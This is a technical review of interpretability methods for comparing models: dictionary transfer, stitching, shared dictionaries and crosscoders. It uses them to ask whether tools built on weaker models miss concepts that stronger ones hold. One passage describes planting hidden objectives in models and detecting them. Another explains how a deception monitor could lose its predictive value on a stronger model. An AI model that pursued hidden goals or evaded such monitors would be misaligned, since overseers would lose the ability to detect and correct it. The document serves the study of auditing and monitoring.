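Researchers comparing dictionaries from two models can easily mistake a difference between the dictionaries for a difference between the models. Suppose a weak model and a strong model represent a certain chemical compound in the same way, and the compound is rare enough that each model's dictionary has an even chance of including it. If the two chances are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that only the strong model's dictionary will include it. Someone comparing the dictionaries would then wrongly conclude that the strong model had learned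 something new. With thousands of concepts about this rare, there would be hundreds of these false discoveries.

Even equally capable models produce somewhat different dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model that differed from the first only in its random seed, then matched each entry in the first model's dictionary to the entry in the second's that was active on the most similar text. The median correlation was 0.72, higher than the 0.46 for individual neurons but well below 1. Peng and colleagues compared the 131,072-entry dictionaries of their two embedding models and found about 11,000 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 with at least 0.5. The shared features included trade tariffs and half-angle identities in trigonometry. Most entries had no match at either threshold, but some of the mismatch must come from the dictionaries rather than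 the models.

Peng and colleagues speculate that all models might draw on one set of atomic features, with larger models learning more of them. If so, a weaker model's dictionary would be largely correct for a stronger model but incomplete, and enlarging it would never add the features that only the stronger model had learned.

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design, always with 32 active entries. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. A company that used the same dictionary size for each larger model would therefore leave more unexplained each time.

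This result would make sense if larger models have more features. But they might instead use more features at once, which a dictionary limited to 32 at a time would capture poorly, or have more of the structure that dictionaries cannot reconstruct. Any extra features could also be finer versions of familiar ones. The experiment measured only total error, so it cannot show which concepts, if any, the larger models had gained.

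## Carrying an existing dictionary over to another model

Researchers who compare separately trained dictionaries can mistake accidents of training for differences between the models. They can avoid part of this problem by applying one dictionary to both models. If a weaker model's dictionary describes a stronger model well, people can reuse its labels. If it does badly, its failures might show where the stronger model has concepts that the dictionary lacks.

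Two experiments on reusing a dictionary in another model seem to conflict. When researchers moved a small model's dictionary into a larger model, it left about twice as much variance unexplained. When another group attached new models to a frozen dictionary, the models did about as well as with their own dictionaries. But the second group trained far more for each new model, so its high scores are weaker evidence that the old vocabulary fits.

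### Joining two models with a stitch

Activations from two models don't line up, and they can even have different lengths. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, translate between them with a stitch. If x is the smaller model's activation and y is the larger model's activation for the same text, the stitch has one map in each direction:

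y ≈ Ux + u

x ≈ Vy + v

Here U and V are matrices, and u and v are offsets. Training on web text reduces the error of each map and the error after applying one map and then the other, so each map roughly undoes the other. Both models in a pair come from the same family and divide text into the same tokens.

To test a stitch, the researchers ran the lower layers of one model, translated the activation, and used the upper layers of the other model to predict the next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

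| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large into small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

For Gemma, transferring from the smaller model to the larger one raises the loss from the larger model's own 2.36 to 3.28. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls from about 9% to under 4%. Transferring in the other direction raises the loss much less, from the smaller model's own 2.52 to 2.73. This is what one would expect if the larger model represents most of what the smaller one does, and more.

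But missing concepts can't explain the whole loss. The combination, at 3.28, also does worse than the small model alone, so the map must lose information that the small model's own upper layers can use. The last column doesn't depend on what the small model has learned, because the larger model does all the computing and its activation only passes through the smaller space. For Gemma, this loses 0.30, about a third of the 0.92 lost in going from small to large.

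### Moving the dictionary

With a stitch, the small model's dictionary can process the larger model's activations in three steps: translate y down, apply the dictionary, and translate the result back up. In the notation used earlier for a sparse autoencoder, this is

h = ReLU(E(Vy + v) + b)

ŷ = U(Dh + c) + u

Multiplying out the brackets gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the larger model, with

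E′ = EV, b′ = Ev + b, D′ = UD, c′ = Uc + u.

Each entry keeps its number and label but gets a new direction. The table shows how well this works without further training. The added loss is the rise in prediction loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Pair | Unexplained variance, original on small model | Unexplained variance, moved to large model | Added loss, original | Added loss, moved |
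|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For Gemma, the original dictionary leaves 21% of the 2B model's variance unexplained, and the moved one leaves 42% of the 9B model's. Chen and colleagues give no figure for a dictionary trained on the 9B model itself, which would be the fairest comparison, but they say that the moved dictionaries are certainly worse than fully trained ones.

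A moved dictionary is more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia 160M, one trained this way reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less compute than a dictionary trained from scratch, even counting the compute used for the stitch. Its entries also turned less from their starting directions than randomly initialised ones did. Many old labels might therefore still apply, but someone would have to check them, because an entry that has turned may respond to something else.

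### Directions outside the smaller space

The moved dictionary receives the larger model's activations only after the matrix V has compressed them to the length of the smaller model's. More training on the small model cannot remove this limit.

A toy example uses the earlier dictionary, with entries for tennis, England and baking, and a larger model whose activations have three numbers instead of two. The stitch keeps the first two numbers and drops the third.

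| Active in the larger model | Activation y | Moved entries (tennis, England, baking) | Rebuilt ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| New concept, entirely outside the smaller space | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| New concept, partly outside it | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |

No entry responds to the new concept in the second row. In the third row, the dictionary reports weak tennis.

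Activations have 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so the matrix V sends at least 3,584 − 2,304 = 1,280 independent directions to zero. Any change along those directions leaves every entry's value unchanged, whether the dictionary has 16,000 entries or a million. The rebuilt activations can likewise vary along at most 2,304 independent directions.

A new feature is unlikely to lie entirely in the blind part, because a random direction in the larger space has on average 64% (2,304/3,584) of its squared length in the part that V preserves. New features would therefore mostly behave as in the third row, weakly activating a few old entries whose labels don't describe them.

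Even with this limit, the dictionary can lose less than 36% of the variance, because activations vary much more along some directions than others and the stitch can keep the most important ones. Chen and colleagues offer the limit as only a partial explanation of the poor scores. A dictionary from a weaker model of the same width can still fit poorly, because the weaker model can lack the concept.

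### Concepts that both models have but the stitch loses

Some tools, such as linear probes, transfer well. A probe that computes w·x on the smaller model can compute w·(Vy + v) on the larger one. Chen and colleagues tested this between the two Pythia models on eight classification tasks, and the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model.

They also built classifiers from one to 50 dictionary entries. A classifier retrained on the moved entries nearly matched one that used the larger model's own dictionary. Without retraining, it still beat randomly chosen entries on most tasks but did badly on tasks about code and language. All these tasks involve concepts that the smaller model already represents, so success on them doesn't show that the moved dictionary covers every concept in the larger model.

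To steer the model toward each of 20 European languages, the researchers subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on the same text in that language. They added the resulting direction to the model's activations while it answered 163 prompts, none of which asked for a reply in that language. The table gives the share of replies in the target language.

| Language | 2B, its own direction | 9B, its own direction | 9B, direction moved from 2B |
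|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |

Both models have a direction that makes them answer in Greek, but the one moved from the smaller model to the larger almost never works. Neither model lacks the concept, so the failure must come from the stitch. The directions that moved well were mostly for languages that appear more often in the web text used to train the stitch. For French, the moved direction works far better than the larger model's own, so a model's own direction is not always the best one available for it.

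A failed transfer does not by itself show that a concept is new, because a stitch can lose familiar concepts that are rare in its training text. It can probably also lose specialised concepts that only a stronger model has, and the two failures look the same.

To test which features transfer well, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but unrelated content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They called a feature structural if it was active on every version, such as a feature for the last comma in a list. They called all other features, such as one for food, semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly.

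They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, which would fit the worry about missing concepts. A simpler explanation is that structural features tend to be more common, so training a stitch to reduce average error favours them.

An entry can also keep its old role and gain another. One entry in GPT-2 small switched off an attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. After the move to GPT-2 medium, it switched off one head and switched on another, so its old label would be correct but incomplete.

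### One dictionary for several models

Ognev and colleagues train a dictionary on several models from the start, in a design they call SharedSAE. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and so its own direction for each of the 32,768 entries, but a given entry should be active on the same inputs in every model. For example, entry 8319 responds to the word "free" in all four original models, so one label can serve them all.

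Training works as follows:

1. The researchers align the text so that every model's activation refers to the same passage, even though the models divide it into different tokens.
2. Each model's encoder scores every entry. The training program puts the scores on a common scale, adds them up and activates the top 128 entries for all the models. Half the time, it uses the scores of one randomly chosen model instead.
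3. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's activation, and also has to do so from the other models' scores.

The four models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. When each model selected entries independently of the others, the shared dictionary explained 0.803 of the variance on average, which is 96.6% of the 0.831 explained by separate dictionaries.

To attach another model later, the researchers freeze the shared part and train only a new encoder and decoder. They tested this by leaving out each original model in turn and then attaching it. This achieved 0.97 to 0.98 of the explained variance of a dictionary trained only for that model. The ratio was 0.97 for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture, and 1.01 for both Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Hunyuan-1.8B.

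### What gets retrained

Chen et al. and Ognev et al. used different models and dictionaries, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But Ognev et al. also tried other ways of attaching models to their own frozen dictionary, which gives a fairer comparison.

| What researchers train for the new model | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear maps into an older model and back | 0.69 | 0.67 |
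| A decoder only | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| An encoder and a decoder | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The figures are explained variance as a share of what the model's own dictionary achieves. The first method closely resembles the stitch and again does badly. For Gemma-3-1B, this is because the linear map loses a lot between the two models. The width limit can't be the reason, since Gemma-3-1B's activations have 1,152 numbers, fewer than the 2,048 in those of the older model, Qwen3-1.7B.

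The decoder-only method comes from Wu and Che's *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). Older models process the text and determine which dictionary entries are active, and the new decoder approximates the new model's activation from those entries. Wu and Che built such a dictionary from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and then attached a fifth. The decoder left 59% of the variance in the fifth model's activations unexplained when that model was Mistral, and 73% when it was Qwen2.5. When Mistral and Qwen2.5 were included in the original training, the figures were 35% and 53%.

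This method can't detect a concept that only the new model has, because the new model isn't used to choose the entries. At best, the older models have entries for other things that tend to occur in the same texts as that concept.

Training a new encoder removes that restriction and lets each entry have a direction anywhere in the new model's activation space. But it also makes a good score weaker evidence that the entries kept their meanings. With 32,768 freely trained directions, the new model could in principle end up with a good dictionary of its own under the old labels. The old meanings stay in place only because the older models select the active entries for half of the training. They can't do this for all of the training, however. When Qwen3.5-2B was trained only on their selections, it reached less than half of its own dictionary's explained variance once it had to select entries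 without them.

Ognev and colleagues therefore checked the meanings separately. The median correlation between an entry's activations in an attached model and in the original models was about 0.79. Of the 50 places in the text where an entry was most active in each model, a median of about 32 were the same. Both figures match those for models included from the start. So most entries keep roughly their old meaning, but medians could miss a few hundred entries that had changed completely.

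### Whether the labels carry over

A shared label saves work only if it is good. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 entries, had a language model label them, and tested each label on all four models. Only 10.6% of the tests passed their strict clarity threshold, about the same as for the best of the separate dictionaries. Labels that were clear in at least one model did carry over, with an average clarity of 0.85 across all four.

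In another check, the researchers labeled 90 entries using each model's strongest examples separately, and 88 entries received the same label each time. But the researchers chose these entries partly because they were active in many models and had correlated activations, so the result doesn't apply to the whole dictionary.

The evidence about what the entries do is weaker. A label counts as faithful if changing the entry's strength changes the model's output in the way the label suggests. Clear shared labels scored 0.28 for faithfulness, and 0.21 when carried across models. The separate dictionaries scored 0.32 to 0.41. The gap between shared and separate dictionaries is not statistically significant with so few labels, but all the scores are low.

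The researchers also scored how strongly each labelled entry was tied to the model's input and to its output. Across pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 and the output scores at 0.48. When they amplified the same entry in two models and listed the 30 tokens it promoted most, the typical overlap was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched entries. The true agreement is probably higher, because this measure doesn't match words that mean the same thing in different languages. For example, an entry for rock layers promoted English words in Gemma-3 and Chinese ones in Qwen3.

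An old label therefore predicts which texts activate an entry better than it predicts how the new model uses that entry. A company that monitors an entry for deception needs to know both. If a stronger model uses the entry differently, the monitor could respond to the same texts as before but be of little use for predicting what the model is about to do.

### Models of similar ability

All the SharedSAE models have between 1 and 2 billion parameters and broadly similar abilities. Each probably has few concepts that the others lack, so the experiment hardly tests the gap between a weaker and a stronger model. Ognev and colleagues say that larger models and languages other than English remain untested.

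The researchers looked for entries that only one model uses. At first 1,397 seemed to qualify, but with more text most turned out to be shared or too rare to classify. After further checks, 24 entries responded in only one model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma-3. The small number could mean that the models have converged on the same concepts, but the training method also favours shared entries, because it rewards those that help to rebuild all four models.

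Suppose researchers attached an existing dictionary to a much stronger model that had an extra concept. The new encoder could express the concept as a combination of old entries, which would be accurate if people could work out the combination. It could instead reuse an entry that the model otherwise rarely needs, making that entry's label wrong. Or it could leave the concept out. The first two options would keep the explained variance high, and the third might barely lower it.

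### How a score near 97% can hide a missing concept

Ognev and colleagues measured explained variance on 20,000 tokens. A concept that is active on one token in 100,000 would appear there 0.2 times on average. There is an 82% chance that it wouldn't appear, in which case a dictionary without it would get the same score as one with it.

A longer test would help very little. Suppose the concept accounts for a fifth of the variance on each token where it is active, which is a lot for one concept. If the dictionary misses it completely, explained variance falls by

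0.2 × 1/100,000 = 0.000002.

The table starts from the SharedSAE average and assumes that the separate dictionaries, which average 0.831, have entries for all the concepts in question.

| Concepts missed, each active on 1 token in 100,000 | Explained variance | Share of the separate dictionaries' score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.803 | 96.6% |
| 1 | 0.802998 | 96.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.801 | 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.783 | 94.2% |

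Losing a thousand concepts would worsen the result by 0.002, which is less than the difference of up to 0.003 that Ognev and colleagues found between training runs. A shortfall of 3.4% could equally mean that every entry is slightly less precise or that about 14,000 rare concepts are missing entirely.

The real effect on the ratio could be smaller still, because a separate dictionary may lack the same concepts. Under the rule Anthropic found for Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 32,768 entries has an even chance of including a concept active on one token in about 33,000, and the concept here is three times rarer. If both dictionaries lack it, the ratio stays the same, so even a score of 1.01 gives no information about the concept.

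The tests of individual entries could also miss the concept. They used 300,000 tokens, in which the concept would appear about three times. An entry that responded only to the concept would be left out of both the comparison of strongest examples, which included only entries selected at least 50 times, and the correlations, which required at least 10. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages give little weight to rare tokens.

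Averages can also mislead when one direction dominates the activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance. Nearly 99.9% of that variance lay along a single direction, which the dictionaries reconstructed almost perfectly, but they missed 33% of the variance in the other directions, where most features would be. The SharedSAE models had no such extreme activations at the layers tested, so their scores don't have this particular problem.

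Choosing more relevant text helps only a little. If the rare concept were active on one token in a hundred in research mathematics, missing it would lower the score on that text by only 0.002. On the tokens where the concept is active, the unexplained share might double from 0.2 to 0.4. Researchers could look for such tokens one by one, but they would also find many that the dictionary reconstructs badly for other reasons.

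### Wider models in a space of fixed width

A related design shows that some common tests reveal little about lost information. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connects models through a shared 3,072-dimensional space instead of a shared dictionary. It trains the space on four models, freezes it, and gives each later model only a linear map into the space and another out of it. Probes and dictionaries trained in the space work for every connected model.

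In one test, the researchers took a text's position in the shared space according to one model and searched for the same text among 3,600 positions from another model. They found the right text at least 99% of the time for every model they attached later. But when they sent an activation into the shared space and back, much more of it was lost for wider models than for narrower ones.

| Model | Width | 3,072 / width | Variance recovered |
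|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 3,072 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The last two columns are close because Kim and colleagues first rescale the activations so that most directions count about equally. A 3,072-dimensional space can then hold roughly that fraction of a wider model. They caution that the models also differ in family and architecture, so width may not be the only cause. Still, the model with 10 billion parameters loses less than the two with about 7 billion, which suggests that width matters more than parameter count here.

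Matching texts is easy even after much information is lost, because a text's general topic and wording are usually enough to identify it. Replacing OLMo-2-7B's activations with the recovered version also raised its average prediction loss by only 0.043. Because that figure is an average, it doesn't show whether the lost quarter of the rescaled variance is mostly unimportant or matters only on rare tokens.

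The design also failed for five of nine candidate models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, which Kim and colleagues rejected before training because a linear map couldn't connect them to a Llama model. The map matched at most 5% of texts for each of these five, and over 98% for each of the other four. A failed linear map doesn't show that two models have different concepts, since Ognev and colleagues attached a smaller Gemma-3 model by training a full encoder and decoder.

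In one experiment, they translated OLMo's activations for use with a tool that describes Qwen2.5-7B's activations in sentences, then trained a classifier to sort the texts into nine categories from these descriptions. The classifier was right 85% of the time overall, but it recognised only 6% of the texts about sentiment, a familiar concept, against at least 86% in every other category. A probe in the shared space could still detect sentiment well from OLMo's activations, so the information was lost later, in the translation or the description.

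### A second dictionary for what the first one misses

Wu and Che train a second dictionary on the error instead of reducing it to a score. They attach the new model to the old dictionary, subtract the reconstructed activation from the real one, and look for features in what remains. A concept that the old dictionary misses could then get its own entry, but only if it is common enough for the second dictionary to learn.

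To test this, they gave Mistral and Qwen2.5 three hidden objectives each, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand. In all six cases, the top-ranked entry in the second dictionary matched the hidden objective. In Mistral, the top-ranked entry did not match the objective in either an ordinary dictionary or a crosscoder, which is trained on two models at once.

These objectives involved ideas that people already understand, and Wu and Che knew what they had planted. Searching for unknown concepts would be harder, because the old dictionary left more than half of each model's variance unexplained. Much of that remainder must be familiar features that the decoder failed to reconstruct, so an entry for a new concept could be hidden among thousands for old ones.

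## Searching for features that only one of two models has

Wu and Che's second dictionary collects whatever the first one missed, whether or not the older models have it. A more direct way to look for new concepts is to train one dictionary on two models at once and see which entries only one of them uses. Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, do this.

In principle, training a crosscoder on a weak model and a strong one would reveal the concepts that only one of them has. So far, researchers have mostly compared models of similar ability, and the clearest differences they have found come from what developers trained each model to say or refuse.

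### One list of entries, two sets of directions

A crosscoder takes the activations of two models on the same text and turns them into a single list of entry strengths, h. It then rebuilds each model's activation from that list, with separate directions for each model:

x̂₁ = D₁h + c₁

x̂₂ = D₂h + c₂

Every entry therefore has two directions, d₁ and d₂. They don't have to resemble each other, so a crosscoder, unlike a stitch, needs no linear map between the two models. The length of each direction shows how much the entry contributes to its model's rebuilt activation. If model 2 has nothing that matches the entry, any contribution would only add error to that model's rebuilt activation, so training should shrink d₂ to zero.

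The relative decoder norm expresses this as a number from 0 to 1. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, define it for model 1 as

R = ‖d₁‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖).

Here are four entries with invented lengths.

| Entry | Length in model 1 | Length in model 2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Baking | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Copyright warnings | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
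| Tax law | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

Jiralerspong and Bricken use cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2 in one of their tests. With these cut-offs, the entry for copyright warnings is exclusive to model 1, the entry for tax law is exclusive to model 2, and the other two entries are shared.

### Why a crosscoder misses some differences and invents others

Training the dictionary minimises the total error across both models, which favours shared features. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of tokens, and leaving either one out adds 1 to the squared error of any model that has it. An entry for a feature that both models have reduces the total error by an average of 0.02 per token, while an entry for a feature that only one has reduces it by 0.01. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, it will learn the shared one. Training also favours common features, so the dictionary is especially likely to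 miss a rare concept that only the stronger model has.

The original crosscoder could also make the opposite mistake, which was to make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Its training penalised each active entry by λ times its strength times the combined length of its two directions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this penalty causes the mistake.

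In the first, the penalty removes the weaker of the two directions. Suppose an entry has strength 1 and the feature's true length in a model is c. Training chooses the length d that minimises

(c − d)² + λd,

which gives d = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature of length 2 in one model and 0.4 in the other gets lengths of 1.5 and 0. Its relative norm is 1, although both models have it.

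In the second case, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two entries. A single entry with lengths 1 and 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ. Two entries, one with lengths 1 and 0 and the other with lengths 0 and 1, incur λ each, which adds up to the same penalty. Both solutions also rebuild the activations equally well, so training does not favor the shared entry.

Minder and colleagues looked for both mistakes in Gemma 2 2B by comparing the base version, which only continues text, with the version trained to chat. The original crosscoder produced 3,176 entries that seemed exclusive to the chat version. The researchers tested how well each entry's direction helped explain the base model's activations and found that most of the entries were not specific to the chat version.

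The fix was to replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active entries. Splitting a feature then takes two places under the cap, and nothing pushes weak directions to zero. Most of the exclusive entries from this version passed the same test. They included entries for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and reasons to refuse a request. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies.

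These entries also affected the model's output. Minder and colleagues took 3,176 entries with the most extreme relative norms, added some of them to the base model's activations and passed the result to the chat model's upper layers. Over the first few tokens of a reply, adding the more exclusive half of the entries closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. But over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as all its entries together. The crosscoder therefore has no entries to label for some of what chat training changed.

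The type of shared dictionary also affects how exclusive its entries appear to be to one model. Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with two earlier designs on the same four models. Most SharedSAE entries applied about equally to all four models, while most entries in the earlier designs applied almost entirely to one model in at least one pair. Since the models were the same, the difference came from the training methods.

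### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken counter the bias toward shared features by dividing the dictionary into three parts before training. The first part can rebuild only model 1's activations, the second only model 2's, and the third both. Training can't turn an entry in the first part into a shared entry, because that entry can't be used to rebuild model 2's activations.

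They first tried this on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They created 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and made 51 exclusive to each model, 102 in total. Each artificial activation was a sum of a few concepts. For the second model, they passed the concepts through a random linear map to imitate a different architecture. A concept counted as found if an entry's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's.

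The partitioned crosscoder found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than the standard crosscoder did. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. Both designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the partition shortened the delay.

It also usually produced more false positives. Some reserved entries matched shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, because people can check a false positive but can't check a feature that the tool never found. In this test, exclusive concepts were about as common as shared ones. Concepts that only a stronger model has may be much rarer, and so harder to find.

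With the partition, the relative norm is also no longer evidence of a difference between the models. Even if the two models were identical, training would still fill the reserved parts, and every entry there would have a relative norm of exactly 0 or 1. Researchers therefore need a separate test.

### Politics, copyright and hiking trails

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two pairs of real models. The first pair was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The second was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Each crosscoder had 131,072 entries, with 5% reserved for each model, and trained on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chats.

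The most striking entry reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the entry made Qwen defend the government, while weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Narrower entries covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's loans to poorer countries. Llama had an entry for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority.

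In the second comparison, the DeepSeek model also had a feature for alignment with the Communist Party. GPT-OSS had one that controlled whether it refused requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening this feature made the model cite copyright when refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it made the model try to reproduce copyrighted texts, though it mostly made them up.

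Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features because of earlier research, but they did not know about the copyright feature in advance, so the method can reveal differences that nobody was looking for. But it does so unreliably. When they trained the Llama and Qwen crosscoder three times from different random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, while the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice.

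To check whether an entry was really exclusive, they gave it a score from 1 to 5:

1. Translate the entry's direction into the other model with a stitch.
2. Steer both models at a range of strengths while they answer open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
3. Ask Claude Opus 4.1 to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the two models' changes in behaviour are.
4. Subtract the rating from 6.

An entry for legal language scored 1, because it made both models fixate on the word "problem". An entry for floating islands scored 5. It made Llama describe a floating island resort, while Qwen started repeating that "the user is the user". The main political and copyright entries all scored 5. Among entries with understandable effects, the reserved entries scored 5 more often than the most one-sided entries of a standard crosscoder.

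A score of 5 can also mean that the stitch failed, as it did with Chen and colleagues' direction for answering in Greek. Qwen's outputs in the floating islands example look more like the result of a failed stitch than of Qwen lacking the concept of a floating island.

A random sample of entries with the maximum score supports this reading. The Llama entries included hiking trails and severe winter weather, and the Qwen entries included leap years, dowries and installing software on Linux. Neither model is likely to lack these concepts. Both models also had reserved entries for hacking, violence and sexual content, which Jiralerspong and Bricken regard as likely false positives.

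They caution that when an entry is exclusive to one model, the other may lack that representation but still have the concept. Llama may represent alignment with the Communist Party without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. The two models could also represent a concept equally well but use it differently because their developers rewarded different answers.

The main features found in these comparisons all have familiar names, and they reflect choices about politics, copyright and safety more than ability. For example, a model that refuses to quote song lyrics isn't more capable than one that agrees. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* presents the method as a way to find behavioural differences in new models, which is useful but is a different goal from finding concepts that weaker models lack. The comparisons are good evidence that models with different training have different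 features, but little evidence about what greater ability adds.

### The entries that the search set aside

The search also removed uninterpretable entries, which matter most for the model-to-human gap. Claude labelled each entry, and Jiralerspong and Bricken called an entry interpretable if its label scored at least 80% in a detection test with ten activating examples and ten random ones.

| Entries in the Llama and Qwen comparison | Reserved for Qwen | Reserved for Llama |
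|---|---|---|
| All | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Live | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Live and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Live but not interpretable | 800 | 1,045 |
| Flagged for closer study | 251 | 351 |

If one model had a concept that Claude could not recognise, the concept's entry would probably be among the 1,845 that were live but not interpretable. It could also be among the interpretable entries but have the wrong label, like the primes labelled "odd numbers below 20".

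Even a correctly labelled entry might have been overlooked. There were too many interpretable entries to read by hand, so Claude flagged those related to harm, such as deception, violence or medical misinformation. Claude would not have flagged a new and harmless idea in algebra. To get an exclusivity score, an entry also had to change its own model's behaviour in a way that Claude could understand.

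Most of the 1,845 entries are probably not new concepts. The two models have about the same number of parameters, and Minder and colleagues found that with the original penalty, the entries wrongly classed as exclusive to one model were also the hardest to interpret. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a cap instead, which largely avoids that problem, but their partition also creates false positives. Researchers could narrow the list with a test that needs no labels, such as asking a model to find the odd one out among an entry's text examples. They could then check whether the remaining entries are active on problems that only one of the two models solves.

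### The same model at different stages of training

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, is a better-controlled test of weak against strong than comparing separate models. Later checkpoints are usually more capable than earlier ones, but they have the same architecture and divide text into the same tokens.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints. One comparison used Pythia models after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. The paper measured how much each entry affected the model's output at each checkpoint, rather than relying only on the lengths of directions. For example, an entry for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its total effect at the first checkpoint, 33% at the second and 15% at the third.

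Simple features like this one, and features that the researchers could not interpret, tended to fade as training went on, while detectors for higher-level grammar emerged and grew stronger. A dictionary made only from the first checkpoint could easily have lacked entries for these detectors. This is fairly direct evidence that a stronger model can have useful features that a weaker one barely uses. But people already have words for this grammar, so the features belong to the model-to-model gap, not the model-to-human one.

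The fading of uninterpretable features is mildly reassuring, but the finding comes from a few entries with the largest and smallest effects. It also concerns language, where people are experts and the models are weak. The trend could reverse once a model learns things that the people studying it don't know.

The crosscoders were also less accurate when the checkpoints were further apart in training. Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions usually raised the prediction loss by less than 0.2, but for checkpoints that were further apart, it raised the loss by about 0.35, and the crosscoders had more dead entries. If the same holds for larger models, crosscoders will be least accurate after a large jump in ability, when the weaker model's vocabulary is most likely to be out of date.

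*Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a crosscoder fitted jointly to all the checkpoints of a training run. Each entry keeps its number throughout but has a separate direction at each checkpoint, so researchers can watch a feature appear or decay without matching entries between dictionaries. When the length of an entry's direction is plotted across checkpoints, a rising curve means that the feature has become more prominent. Only the shape of the curve is meaningful, because lengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 at three checkpoints could equally be 0.2, 1 and 2 if the entry's activation strengths were halved. Researchers therefore can't tell which of two features matters more by comparing their curves.

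Another promising test compares a base model with a version trained to reason, which may solve problems that the base model can't. Minder and colleagues included models trained for reasoning and medical knowledge by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The penalty again made some features falsely appear exclusive to one model, and the cap again improved the results. The comparison is therefore feasible, but these results don't show that reasoning training creates new concepts.

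Crosscoders have a particular problem when one model is a further-trained version of the other. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) compared a base model with its chat version and found that the features labeled as exclusive to each were similar in number and responded to similar texts. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found these "mirror features" when they tried their partitioned design on models before and after further training, and concluded that their method can struggle with such pairs.

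Even a truly exclusive entry would be ambiguous because, as Minder and colleagues point out, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to activate in new situations. A lot of earlier research suggests that further training mostly strengthens and redirects what a model already has, though Minder and colleagues don't consider the question settled. If further training does work this way, a reasoning model could be far more capable than its base model while using almost the same concepts.

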